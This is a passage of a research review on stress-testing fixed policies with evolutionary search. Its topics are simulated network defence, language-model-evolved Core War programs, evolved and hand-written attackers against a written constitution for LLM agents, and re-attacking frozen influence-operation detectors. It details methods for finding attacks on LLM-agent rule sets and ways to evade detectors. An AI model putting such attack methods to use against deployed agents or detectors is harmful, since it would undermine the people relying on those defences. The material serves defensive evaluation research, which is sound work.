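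But random restarts are a simpler remedy for a search that gets stuck, and a climb that stops after two rounds is quick to repeat. Rush also ran climbs against a fixed defender, and their results suggest that restarts would have helped. In one typical configuration, the attackers' scores had a median of about 38, an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 99. Most climbs therefore found weak attacks, but a few found very damaging ones, and a tester needs to keep only the best.

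Coevolution also often stalled because many of its random starting strategies were so weak that neither side had anything to adapt to. The thesis does not compare the two methods' attacks against the same defenders with the same budget, so it is unclear which method would have done better.

One-sided search can reveal a good deal about a fixed defence. In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014) studied a defence that keeps changing a computer's operating system so that an intruder's tools stop working. They compared two fixed policies. The diversity policy rotates through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in that order. The random policy picks from five systems, including those three, and never uses the same one twice in a row.

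In each round, the attacker invests in a tool for breaking into one of the systems. A tool takes about 25 rounds to develop and always works on its target. It may also work on another system, with a probability equal to the similarity between that system's code and the target's. The four Linux systems have similarities of 0.59 to 0.87 with one another, but only 0.03 to 0.04 with FreeBSD. The attacker earns nothing until it has succeeded three times in a row.

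A genetic algorithm evolved 30 attack strategies against each policy for 100 generations, in each of 100 runs. The attackers invested heavily in FreeBSD against the diversity policy but mostly avoided it against the random policy.

Under the rules of the game, an investment plan that suits one policy is a poor choice against the other. Under the diversity policy, any three consecutive rounds include FreeBSD, and an attacker with tools for only Fedora and Debian would get past it about 7 per cent of the time. Under the random policy, 45 per cent of three-round stretches contain no FreeBSD (4/5 × 3/4 × 3/4), so the attacker can wait for such a stretch.

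The search also showed that the better policy depends on the length of the game. The diversity policy did better in games of 75 rounds, when attackers had little time to finish all three tools, but the random policy did better in games of 125 rounds. Winterrose and colleagues did not let the defender adapt, which they left for later work. The problem may have been fairly easy, though, since the best strategies already showed the same investment pattern in the first, random generation.

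### What the simulators leave out

All of these results describe attacks in simple network simulations. CANDLES represents a network as a set of machines and connections, with no traffic or communication protocols. In the CyberBattleSim experiments, a defender can reinstall a compromised machine but cannot patch the flaw that let the attacker in, and the agents work only on the network they trained on. In SNAPT, a defender can escape the consequences of an attack by delaying it until the game ends.

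People are the largest omission. Users in CAGE 4 sometimes open a phishing email by chance, which may give red a new foothold, but red has no action for writing a more convincing email or choosing whom to send it to.

Evolution can also exploit whatever a simulator gets wrong. In one CANDLES experiment, Rush removed the penalty for lost productivity, and the defenders almost immediately learned to disconnect every machine. This stops an intruder from spreading, but no organisation could work that way. Some attackers evolved a similarly crude strategy of staying on the first machine and searching it repeatedly. Rush reports that neither side evolved entirely new strategies in the second version of CANDLES, and could not say whether the cause was the simulator or the nature of network security.

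An emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines, would be a more demanding test. CybORG has one that runs on Amazon's cloud service and is meant for testing trained agents, but Hemberg and colleagues left using it for future work.

O'Reilly and colleagues describe DARK-HORSE, a project that did use emulation. It evolved ways of scanning a network against ways of disguising it with decoys. The contests took place on Mininet, which emulates a network on a single computer, and the attackers used Nmap, a standard scanning tool. The search found network configurations that made scans much easier to detect, and scans that were more likely to go unnoticed. This is better evidence than a score from an abstract model, but it covers only the reconnaissance that precedes an attack. None of these studies reports testing an evolved attack on a working organisation's network.

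## Programs that fight in Core War

A simulated network leaves out much of what a real intruder could do. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the simulated computer is the whole game, so any attack that works in the simulator works in the game. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve Core War programs, some against one fixed opponent and others against a growing series of opponents. It also tested the evolved programs against programs not used in the search, which the CAGE 4 study did not do.

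### The game

Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a low-level language with instructions for operations such as copying a memory cell or jumping to another address. The simulator loads two or more warriors at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. It then executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior starts with one process, meaning one point at which its code is running, and can start more. A process ends when it executes a DAT instruction, and a warrior is eliminated when it has no processes left.

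The memory makes no distinction between code and data, so a warrior can kill an opponent by copying a DAT into a cell the opponent is about to execute. A warrior can also rewrite or copy itself.

*Core War*, an introduction for beginners, calls the three basic techniques stone, scissors and paper. Stone overwrites memory blindly, scissors looks for the opponent before striking, and paper makes copies of itself. Stone usually beats scissors, scissors usually beats paper, and paper usually beats stone. The strategy guide at corewar-docs explains why stone beats scissors. Stone is a short program that litters memory with bombs, and each bomb acts as a decoy while scissors is searching. Scissors also tends to be long, which makes it a large target.

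A human-written warrior is a fixed policy in the sense used so far. It may rewrite its own code during a battle, but it starts every battle with the same code.

### One line of champions

Kumar and colleagues score a warrior by how long it survives and how few others survive with it. A battle of N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its 80,000 steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's points. If one of two warriors dies a quarter of the way through, the winner gets 1.75 points and the loser 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets one point. Each score is an average over 20 battles with different starting positions.

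Random mutation works badly on Redcode because most random changes break the program. Kumar and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make the mutations. They gave the model a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and instructed it to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. The model did not see the results of the warrior's battles. Larger models made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

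The search used MAP-Elites to select which mutants to keep. It sorted warriors into the cells of a grid by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they touched. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, so that only the best one survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

The search proceeds in rounds, the first of which evolves a warrior against a given starting warrior. The best warrior of each round becomes its champion and joins the opponents for later rounds. The method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors.

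In principle, each new champion has to beat all the earlier ones. The search maximises something slightly different, a warrior's score in a battle with all of them at once. A warrior could score well by staying alive while the others destroy each other, even if it would lose to some of them one-on-one.

This setup also differs from the coevolution described at the start of this report because it evolves a single line of warriors instead of separate populations of attacks and defences. Each warrior both attacks and defends, under the same rules as its opponents. Earlier champions never change, so a growing archive of them takes the place of the evolving defenders. A page about the project, Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, leaves simultaneous evolution to future work. Because the game is symmetric, a warrior can raise its score by becoming harder to kill as well as by killing more.

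### Specialists

The first round on its own is a one-sided search. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 mutations or new programs per search. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 per cent of the human ones and beat or tied 96.3 per cent. But on average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the evolved warriors were brittle and that each had probably overfitted to its training opponent.

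The search clearly achieved much more than the language model could alone. Without the search, a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average, and a set chosen by taking the best of eight attempts together beat 22.1 per cent.

The 89.1 per cent figure is the share of targets that at least one of the 294 evolved warriors beat, not the share of searches that beat their own target. If ten warriors each had a 27.9 per cent chance of beating or tying any given target, and their results were independent, 96 per cent of targets would be beaten or tied by at least one of them. Real results are not independent, because some human warriors lose to almost everything and others are hard for any warrior to beat. Still, the collective figure can be high even if the evolved warriors do poorly against the targets they were evolved to beat.

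The figure does set an upper limit on how many searches succeeded. No evolved warrior beat the remaining 32 targets, so at least 32 of the 294 searches failed to beat their own target, and at least 11 failed even to tie. The true number of failures may be higher, but the evolved warriors are so narrow that most of them probably beat the one opponent they evolved against. Each target also got only one search, and restarts would probably have beaten some of the rest. One-sided search was therefore probably enough to beat most known targets, though the published numbers don't prove it.

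### Generalists

In the experiment with many rounds, Kumar and colleagues started a separate run from each of 96 diverse human-written warriors. They varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face, from only the latest one to the latest ten. They then measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one matches.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length used. Each run's only opponents were the human warrior it started from and its own earlier champions, so the warriors had not simply trained on the test.

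One evolved warrior, which the language model named Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 254 of the 317 human warriors and tied with another 14, for a combined 84.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues picked it to show how good the results could be, while the 27.9 per cent figure is an average measured against a different set of opponents, so comparing the two exaggerates the gain.

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran the same code with four newer language models. With one model working alone, the champions reached a peak generality of 65 to 77.5 per cent, depending on the model. These figures are also somewhat inflated because they take the best round of each run, and they come from very few runs and a different set of human-written warriors. Still, they suggest that champions far more general than the average specialist are not a fluke of the original experiment.

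It is less certain that the changing opponents caused the gain. The 96 runs with the longest history lasted 20 rounds each, producing 1,920 grids in total, so each run involved far more searching than a single round. Kumar and colleagues do not report a search of the same total length against one fixed target. Such a search might well have made the warriors more specialised instead of less, but nobody seems to have checked. Another useful control would be a search against several fixed human warriors at once, which would separate the benefit of varied opponents from that of changing ones.

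Generality also depends on which opponents are in the pool. The 317 warriors came from two public collections, and beating a weak one counts as much as beating a champion. Core War players traditionally test against small sets of selected warriors, and corewar.info's *The Corewar Benchmarks* lists several, one of which it describes as state of the art. Results on those sets would show whether the evolved generalists can beat strong warriors or mainly beat ordinary ones.

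### Fewer circles

Core War is a natural place to look for cycling because its stone, scissors and paper strategies beat each other in a circle. Kumar and colleagues counted the sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Using the latest ten champions as opponents produced 77 per cent fewer of these sets than using only the latest one.

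An archive is supposed to keep warriors from returning to old strategies, since a warrior that returns to one loses points if the champion that beat that strategy is still among its opponents.

Kumar and colleagues call the ten-champion version "full" Digital Red Queen, but it does not keep every warrior in a 20-round run. The starting warrior drops out after round 10, then one champion drops out each round. A complete archive might have removed more of the cycles. It would also have made each new champion matter less, since the twentieth warrior would be one opponent among twenty.

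Despite the cycling, the warriors became more general even when their only opponent was the latest champion. For a stress test, the cycling is a reason to replay every champion against the fixed policy P, not just the last one. At 20 battles each, replaying 20 champions takes 400 battles, while a one-sided search of 1,000 candidates takes about 20,000.

### What a tester should want

Specialists and generalists correspond to the two meanings of "stronger". If P is a particular warrior that the tester can run freely, a specialist that beats only P reveals a weakness in P, while a generalist that beats 300 other warriors but loses to P does not.

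If Digital Red Queen starts from P, its first round is exactly the one-sided search that the tester wants. P is then one of two opponents in round 2 and one of ten in round 10, and from round 11 it is no longer included. Later champions therefore don't have to beat P. They might beat it more thoroughly than the first champion did, if evolving against other opponents took the search past a local optimum, but Kumar and colleagues do not report how later champions did against the warriors that their runs started from. A tester with enough computing for 20 rounds could instead run 20 separate searches against P and keep the best result.

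Both experiments count a tie as a success in some of their headline figures, which is sensible when measuring how well a warrior avoids losing. For P's owner, however, a tie means that P survived. Of the 294 targets, 21 tied with at least one evolved warrior and lost to none.

A generalist is valuable when the tester can't search against P directly. Suppose another company owns P, keeps P's code private and allows only three trial battles. A specialist evolved against some other warrior would be a poor choice, because the average specialist beats or ties only about 28 per cent of warriors. A generalist that beats 80 per cent would be a much better choice, provided that P resembles the warriors in the pool.

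The same goes for a P that will soon change. A specialist may depend on a detail such as the exact position of one instruction, so a trivial edit could defeat it without making P any safer in general. A broader attack seems less likely to depend on such details, but the experiments measured breadth across unrelated warriors written by different people, not across successive versions of one warrior. An owner who can guess the next versions could write a few of them and search for an attack that does well against them all, without needing a changing opponent.

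Generalists also better indicate how P would fare against indiscriminate attacks. Someone who writes one warrior to enter against all comers will not tailor it to P, and P's owner may reasonably worry more about such a warrior than about a tailored attack that nobody is likely to build. In that case, the worst-case loss is not the right measure, because it includes tailored attacks.

Measuring a warrior's generality requires it to fight hundreds of others, so Kumar and colleagues tried to predict generality from the code alone. They converted each warrior's code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and fitted a linear formula to those numbers. On warriors not used in the fitting, the formula explained 46 per cent of the variation in generality. A tester with only three trial battles could use a similar formula to discard weak candidates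 without running any battles, although it would predict success against the pool and not against P.

### Do all the runs find the same thing?

Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors. Over the rounds, these lists became more alike across the 96 runs, even though each run had started from a different warrior. Embeddings of the warriors' code, however, varied about as much between runs at the end as at the beginning. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, by different genetic routes.

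Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as the rounds went on. This is less surprising, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition, so the task changed less from round to round.

The convergence across runs could mean that repeated runs reveal few additional weaknesses. Suppose ten warriors each beat 80 per cent of opposing policies. If they all beat the same 80 per cent, the other nine add nothing to the first, and 20 per cent of policies remain undefeated. Ten specialists that each beat a different, independent 28 per cent would leave only about 4 per cent undefeated. A set of narrow attacks can thus defeat more policies than a set of broad ones, if the narrow attacks are varied enough.

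The actual runs did not come close to that extreme. Kumar and colleagues call the convergence weak, and it shows up only in statistics over many runs. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some convergence is unavoidable as warriors improve, since two warriors that beat everybody have identical records. The simplest way to check whether the late champions fail against the same opponents would be to measure the share of human warriors that at least one of the 96 final champions beats. Kumar and colleagues give this collective figure for the specialists but not for the champions.

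Warriors with similar scores may attack in different ways. One may kill P by bombing it and another by outlasting it with thousands of processes, and both would get credit for a win. Their entries would look the same in a table of scores but reveal different weaknesses in P. Since the code stayed varied, concluding that the runs found one weakness 96 times would require examining how each champion wins.

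The grids do show some sign of a favoured strategy, however. Averaged over all 1,920 grids, the best warriors started many processes and touched little of the memory. An opponent has to kill every process to win, so having many is a good defence against nearly anyone. Kumar and colleagues warn that the average is only a rough guide, because the scores in different grids come from different opponents. But if most champions did rely on many processes, a P that copes well with them could look safe and still lose easily to a warrior that searches the memory and strikes once. The grids may well contain such a warrior, in a cell far from the champion's. Running P against every warrior in a grid, not just the champion, would give that warrior a chance to expose the weakness.

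Donaghy and Rastogi looked for a way to preserve more variety. They ran four searches in parallel, each using a different language model to make the mutations, and passed each round's champions between the searches. With about the same total number of model calls, the four searches filled 80.6 per cent of the cells in the grid, compared with 63.0 per cent for a single search. Four searches using the same model filled only 59.0 per cent, so the gain came from mixing the models rather than from splitting up the work.

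They also report that mixing more than doubled the total fitness of all filled cells, from 20.46 to 45.90. This is weaker evidence because part of the rise may come from larger battles. The mixed searches added champions from the other models to their opponents, and in Core War the points available in a battle increase with the number of warriors. The share of filled cells doesn't have this problem, but it counts kinds of behaviour, and a new kind of behaviour is not necessarily a new way to beat P.

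## A written constitution for AI agents under attack

A Core War program runs exactly as written, but a language model has to interpret a policy written in ordinary language, and its interpretation may change from one run to the next. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a policy of this kind, which they call C*, in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. (The first author is not the Kumar of the Core War study.) In May 2026 the group followed up with a study in which attackers evolved against a fixed C*.

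### Seven rules and no enemies

C* is a constitution, a short list of rules that AI agents receive as part of their prompts. The agents run on GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, and move around a small grid gathering wood, stone and gems for building projects. In order of priority, the rules tell an agent to:

1. deposit any resource the team needs as soon as it has one;
2. keep its own deposits above those of the lowest teammate;
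3. gather when it is carrying nothing useful;
4. move towards whatever the team lacks most;
5. give surplus resources to teammates nearby;
6. broadcast a message only on finding a rich cluster;
7. avoid attacking or stealing unless another agent attacks it in the same turn.

The rules in C* came from an evolutionary search in which a language model made the mutations. All the agents in a simulation followed the same constitution, so the search never tested C* against agents with hostile rules. C* has no rule for fleeing, protecting a teammate or recognising an attacker. Rule 7 permits retaliation, but agents may never be able to use it. They all choose their actions at the same time, so none of them can know that it is under attack in the current turn, and a successful attack eliminates the victim.

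### Two factions

The follow-up put three Blue agents and three Red agents on an 8-by-8 grid for 40 turns. Each faction had its own constitution and its own projects, which needed equal amounts of resources. Agents could not see one another's factions.

The score comes from the earlier study:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P is the share of projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive, and C is the rate of aggressive acts. In the follow-up, each faction has its own score, S_B for Blue and S_R for Red, and C counts only attacks on members of the same faction. With these weights, a faction that finishes its projects without losses or friendly fire scores 0.8. The group also removed the floor that had kept scores from falling below zero. P and V cannot be negative, so a faction with a negative score must have attacked its own members. The lowest possible score should be −0.2, but the published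 scores go down to −0.367, so the follow-up apparently counted or weighted friendly fire differently.

The search used OpenEvolve, an open-source program. In each step, it had the language model rewrite a constitution, scored the result over a few games and stored good candidates in a MAP-Elites grid. When both factions evolved, Blue took a step against the latest Red constitution, then Red took a step against the new Blue one. Neither had to face older opponents, so nothing discouraged cycling. For the tests of C*, the group used one-sided search, keeping Blue fixed and letting only Red evolve.

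### Thirty generations against C*

Red started with three rules, which told its agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. Its fitness was its lead over Blue, S_R − S_B. Red never took the lead in 30 generations. Its fitness averaged −0.27 and peaked at −0.079 in generation 10.

Red's lead does not show how robust C* is, because Red can improve its lead by finishing its own projects, which does C* no harm. In the seven generations for which the group gives full scores, C* scored between 0.537 and 0.725. In another run, where Red had no reason to attack, C* scored between 0.65 and 0.73. Red therefore hurt C* noticeably in some generations and hardly at all in others.

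A variant of the game shows how far the two measures can diverge. The group changed the rules so that an agent attacking alone succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, while a coordinated attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Red's average lead fell from −0.27 to −0.66, which the group presents as a successful defence through game design. But over the seven generations with published scores, C* did slightly worse in the new game, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.64 in the old one. Red fell further behind because its own average score dropped from 0.37 to −0.07, which means that Red agents were attacking one another. These are single runs and the difference for C* may be noise, but there is no sign that the change protected it.

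### Twenty lines of code

The group also wrote an attacker by hand, a 20-line program that moves each Red agent towards the nearest agent that isn't an ally and attacks when the two are adjacent. It never gathers anything. It eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8, leaving C* with a score of zero. That speed is plausible, because if each attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time, as in the earlier study, three kills take twelve attempts on average, or four turns for three attackers within reach.

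The comparison with the first search is not quite fair, because the program was designed only to hurt Blue, whereas the search was designed to find attackers that got ahead of Blue. But the program would probably have done better on that measure too. With Blue at zero, Red leads by 0.1 if one of its three agents survives and by 0.3 if all three do. The best attacker from 30 generations of evolution was 0.079 behind Blue.

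The group also ran searches in which Red's fitness was 1 − S_B, so that only damage to C* counted. The table compares these with the other attacks on C*. For the search that selected for Red's lead, the table lists the lowest of the seven published scores.

| Attacker | Selected for | Games per candidate | Lowest score of C* | Final score of C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved for 30 generations | Its own score | 2 | 0.65 | – |
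| Evolved for 30 generations | Its lead over C* | 2 | 0.537 | 0.566 |
| Evolved for 30 generations | Damage to C* | 2 | 0.129 | 0.492 |
| Evolved for 60 generations | Damage to C* | 2 | 0.083 | 0.484 |
| Evolved for 30 generations | Damage to C* | 5 | 0.127 | 0.175 |
| Written by hand | – | – | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Changing the fitness function had a far larger effect than anything else the group tried. The policy that had looked safe for 30 generations lost most of its score once the search optimized the right quantity.

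Even so, no evolved attacker matched the program. The basic idea was already present in the damage searches, whose starting rules were for Red to hunt Blue, identify teammates and avoid productive work. The language-model agents may have carried out their rules less reliably, since they can talk, wander or misjudge a distance, whereas the program attacks every time it can. The program may also have had an unfair advantage, because it needed a way to distinguish allies from enemies and the language-model agents could not see faction labels. Giving those agents the program's strategy as written rules, with and without labels, would help to separate the two explanations.

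If the tester's set of possible attacks contains only written constitutions, it excludes the program, and the worst case for C* within that set is still unknown. This gives little reassurance to anyone who deploys C*, because a real attacker could run a program.

A failed search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and here the bound was loose. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes a similar problem with attacks on systems that infer a program from sample inputs and outputs. The attacks corrupt some of the samples. When a successful attack needed two changes, exhaustive search found one every time, but a search that made the best single change at each step never did, because the first change looked useless until the second was in place.

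The search was also small. If each generation filled its population of six, 30 generations tested about 180 constitutions, compared with 1,000 candidates in each one-sided Core War search. The constitutions all descended from one starting point, so they were not 180 independent attempts.

### Scores that do not conflict

The group's first attempt to attack C* failed for a different reason. Red's fitness was its own score, S_R. Red started with the same sabotage rules, but over 30 generations it turned into a second productive faction. Its score rose from 0.483 to a maximum of 0.602 in generation 7 and then levelled off.

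The correlation between the two factions' scores was +0.088, whereas it would be −1 if one side's gain were always the other's loss. With only 30 generations, that result is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The scoring formula is better evidence, because every term in S_R describes Red's own projects, survivors and friendly fire. Red therefore gains nothing directly by hurting Blue.

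*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* defines coevolution as competitive when a fitness advantage for one population is a disadvantage for the others. Labeling two populations as opponents does not meet this definition. The group restored the conflict by using each population's lead over the other as its fitness, because the two leads, S_R − S_B and S_B − S_R, always sum to zero.

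For a stress test, though, selecting for Red's lead is a compromise, because Red can increase its lead without harming Blue. Suppose Red can spend its turns gathering, which adds 0.2 to its own score, or attacking, which takes 0.1 from Blue's. A search that selects for Red's lead will favor gathering, but if attacking takes 0.3 from Blue, it will favor attacking. Only a search that selects for damage to Blue will favor attacking in both cases.

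In early trials where both factions evolved and each was scored independently, both scores fell towards zero within 15 generations. Neither side had a reason to harm the other, so the cause isn't obvious. It may be a software fault that the group found in other runs. The language model sometimes wrote constitutions that would not load, and the game then returned zero for both sides. Once such a file became the parent of the next generation, its offspring failed as well.

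The same fault could be especially harmful in a search that rewards damage. If the fitness is 1 − S_B and a crash sets S_B to zero, a broken file gets a perfect score. The group says that broken constitutions were sometimes selected, and it has since added a check that rejects them before they can become parents.

Some games have conflict built into their payoffs. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pool, which is multiplied and shared equally. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) describes a version in which six players each get 10 tokens per round and the pool is multiplied by 1.5. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 15 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player earns 22.5 and the others earn 12.5. A faction that seeks only its own profit therefore also hurts the other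 faction.

In the follow-up's version of this game, cooperators and free-riders evolved against each other for 30 generations and finished almost level, at 0.777 and 0.782. The group found similar results with multipliers from 1.2 to 3. If the maximum is 0.8, as in the grid world, both sides did nearly as well as possible, so the free-riders cannot have been doing much harm by then. When Red was instead scored on the damage it did, it held Blue to about 0.2, but Blue's score was already 0.178 in the first generation, and none of the later reported scores is lower. Red's starting rules were to punish cooperators and never contribute, and these were already about as harmful as anything the search found.

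### Lucky attackers

Another problem with the damage searches against C* was that, with two games per candidate, the attackers got worse over time. They held C* to a score of 0.129 in generation 5, but by generation 30 C* scored 0.492. (The group reports 0.492 both for generation 30 and as the average of the last five generations.) The attackers' constitutions had grown from about six rules to eight or nine, and Red's own score had risen. The group infers that Red was acquiring productive rules again, although its starting rules forbade productive work and its fitness did not reward it.

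With five games per candidate, this did not happen. C* stayed between about 0.13 and 0.40 throughout and finished at 0.175.

Noise explains part of the difference. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model what happens when a search keeps the candidate with the highest measured score. Suppose the candidates' true fitness has a standard deviation of s, and the measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's average lead over the typical candidate has two parts:

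real lead = c × s² / √(s² + e²)

lead due to luck = c × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here c depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.27 for six. If s is 0.05 and the result of a single game has an error of 0.15, averaging two games reduces the error to 0.106 and averaging five reduces it to 0.067. With two games, the winner appears better by 0.15 but is really better by 0.03. With five, it appears better by 0.11 and is really better by 0.04. More games make selection more effective and the winner's score less misleading, though even with five, most of the apparent lead is luck.

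MAP-Elites makes this worse, because a candidate with one lucky result can keep better ones out of its cell for a long time. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, warn that under noisy scoring most of the final collection may be such candidates. One of their remedies is to re-evaluate the whole collection every generation.

Noise alone would make the search wander rather than drift in one direction. The group attributes the direction to the language model, which tends to write productive rules when it revises a constitution. When selection is weak, that tendency determines the direction. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's model, if most rewrites are harmful and the candidates hardly differ, a system that keeps every apparent improvement gets steadily worse. Hu and Tang saw signs of this in exploratory runs with small language models, but it did not clearly reappear in a larger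 experiment planned in advance.

The claim that five games stopped the drift rests on one run. The 60-generation search used the same settings as the first two-game search, but it reached its best result, 0.083, in generation 23 instead of generation 5, before it also drifted back. Since runs with the same settings can differ that much, the good result with five games may be partly due to chance. The five-game run also used two and a half times as many games per candidate, so the budgets were not matched.

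Single runs of this kind of search are unreliable in general. Kumar and colleagues ran three single-population searches with identical settings, and the best scores were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve and two similar methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a data-transfer planning task, the method that ranked worst on one run ranked best when they compared the best of 40 runs.

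The drift is less serious for a tester than it looks, because the tester can use the attackers from generations 5 and 23 instead of the last one, if the search has stored them. But their recorded scores are unreliable, because an attacker that did best among 60 generations in only two games was probably lucky as well as good.

The remedy is to retest the finalists in new games. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this in a search for reward functions that help an agent learn. An evolutionary method's three best candidates scored 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 in the search, but 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497 when retested on new random seeds, which reversed the order of the top two. The three best candidates from a plain random search rose from between 0.510 and 0.610 to between 0.619 and 0.632, higher than all three evolved candidates. If the finalists had only been lucky in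 the search, both groups should have scored lower on the retest, so the new seeds may also have been easier, or the evolutionary method may have adapted to the seeds it used.

C* showed a milder version of this, scoring 0.577 in the search that produced it and averaging 0.556 over ten runs. The drop is small, but the ten runs are supposed to include the two from the search, and their published range is 0.550 to 0.570, so no two of them could average 0.577.

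The number of games needed depends on how noisy the scores are. The group recommends at least five per candidate. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved ways of combining small language models to write code, recommends three to five after finding that single runs had overstated its results. Another option is to use little compute on the search and save the repeated games for the finalists. The tester would choose the best attacker with one set of new games and measure its damage with another, because picking the highest scorer inflates its score in the first set too.

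### When both sides evolve

The group's main coevolution experiment started Blue from C* and Red from the sabotage rules, and selected each side for its lead. Blue led for most of the first 12 generations. The gap then closed, and the lead went back and forth in the last ten generations. Red's average lead over the whole run was −0.005.

The final scores are unclear. In one place, the group says that Blue finished on 0.191 with Red ahead by 0.192, which would put Red on 0.383. In another place, it gives Red's score as 0.192, which would make the result almost a tie. A table of selected generations supports the first version.

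Red thus did much better against an evolving Blue than against the fixed C*. Because Blue had changed too, this doesn't establish that coevolution produced stronger attackers. In the seven generations with published scores, the evolving Blue averaged 0.08, compared with 0.64 for C* in the fixed test. Blue's score was negative in three of those seven, so its agents were attacking one another, which C* allows only when an agent is attacked. Selection for a lead had apparently made Blue aggressive in a world where no agent can tell friend from enemy.

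The early generations also suggest that Blue had become an easier target. After one generation of coevolution, Blue scored 0.344. In the fixed test, C* had scored 0.725 after Red had the same single generation to improve. With two games per score, chance may account for some of this gap, but one generation was too short for an arms race to explain it.

### What each side could see

The group repeated the experiment with different access to information. In one version, both factions could see records of what all six agents had done. In another, Red could see all six but Blue could see only its own three. A third version, in which each side saw only its own agents, failed because of the broken constitutions.

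When both sides had full information, Blue led on average until generation 24. Red then overtook it and finished 0.267 ahead. When Blue's view was restricted, Red led in 25 of the 30 generations, by as much as 0.503, and finished 0.415 ahead. The group calls that final lead its strongest result for Red in the grid world.

Red saw more than Blue in the second version only because Blue saw less than it had in the first; Red's information was unchanged. The experiment therefore tested how well a defender adapts without seeing its attacker, and it seems to adapt badly. At the end of the run, Blue scored −0.138 and Red scored 0.277. Red had scored higher than that against the fixed C* in six of the seven published generations, so its large final lead came from the collapse in Blue's score.

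Each version was again a single run, and the leads swung widely. In the restricted version, Red's lead fell from 0.503 in generation 20 to 0.111 in generation 25, then rose to 0.415 in generation 30. The difference between the two versions' final leads, 0.148, is smaller than those swings. The number of generations in which Red led is better evidence, although part of that pattern was there from the start. Red led by 0.264 in generation 1 of the restricted version. Blue's score in that generation, 0.339, was almost the same as in the main coevolution run (0.344) and higher than in the version with full information (0.267). Blue's lack of information had apparently not hurt it yet, so Red's early lead may have been luck.

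None of these results measures damage to C*, and the group reports no replay of any coevolved attacker against it. The group suggests using the evolved Red constitutions to test future sets of rules, but C*, the constitution that Blue started from, was the obvious first target. Playing the 30 Red constitutions from one run against C* five times each would take 150 games, while the search that produced C* took about 180 simulations and cost between $50 and $100. Even a successful replay would have to beat earlier attackers. Those from the damage searches had already reduced C* to about 0.1, and the 20-line program had reduced it to zero.

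Restricting Blue's information would make no difference to that test, because C* does not change between generations in response to information about its attackers. Red's information might matter a great deal, because an attacker that can read C* might exploit the rule that sends each agent towards the resource its team lacks most, for example by waiting at that resource. The group gave Red full information in both versions, so its experiments do not show how much an attacker gains from studying a fixed constitution.

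## Frozen detectors and language-model guards under renewed attack

The searches against C* tested a single policy, so they could not show whether a policy prepared differently would have held up better. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared four detectors of covert influence campaigns, each trained in a different way. They froze each detector and trained new attackers against it with the same budget. The studies of simulated networks had no such common test.

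The new attackers carry out a one-sided search using reinforcement learning instead of a genetic algorithm. The attacker is a neural network, and training raises the probability that it will repeat actions that led to high rewards. Usually there is one network instead of a population, and no recombination. Like a genetic algorithm, this method needs only the outcome of each attempt, so a tester could freeze a defence and re-attack it with a genetic algorithm in the same way. The success rates may not carry over, because the two methods can get stuck in different places.

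### Ten contests and four detectors

An information operation is a campaign whose accounts pose as ordinary users while working for a state or another organisation. Tian and Rizoiu used records of 20 campaigns that Twitter had exposed, 12 for training and 8 for testing. In their simulation, an agent controls one such account. At each step it chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a separate language model writes the text. The detector reads the account's history post by post and can wait, flag the account or classify it as genuine. The simulation penalises a miss twice as heavily as a false alarm.

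The agents had three starting points. Some had learned only to imitate the real campaigns. Others had then learned either to attract reactions from readers or to evade a separate detector. From each starting point, Tian and Rizoiu trained one agent to evade detection, one to gain engagement and one to do both, each in its own contest with a detector that was also learning. A tenth contest served as a control, with an agent that never changed. Both sides sometimes faced stored opponents from earlier in the contest, which is a form of archive.

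Tian and Rizoiu then ran each of the ten resulting agents against every one of the ten resulting detectors and ranked the agents by how often the detectors missed them. Their full method trains a new detector on the ten agents, adding them from easiest to hardest and giving more practice on those it currently misses most.

They re-attacked this detector and three others. One had learned only from the archived campaigns, one had coevolved with a single agent from the evasion start, and one had trained on the ten agents in random order. The first number in each cell below is the miss rate for an agent from the earlier contests. The second is the miss rate for new attackers trained for 100 rounds against the frozen detector, averaged over five runs.

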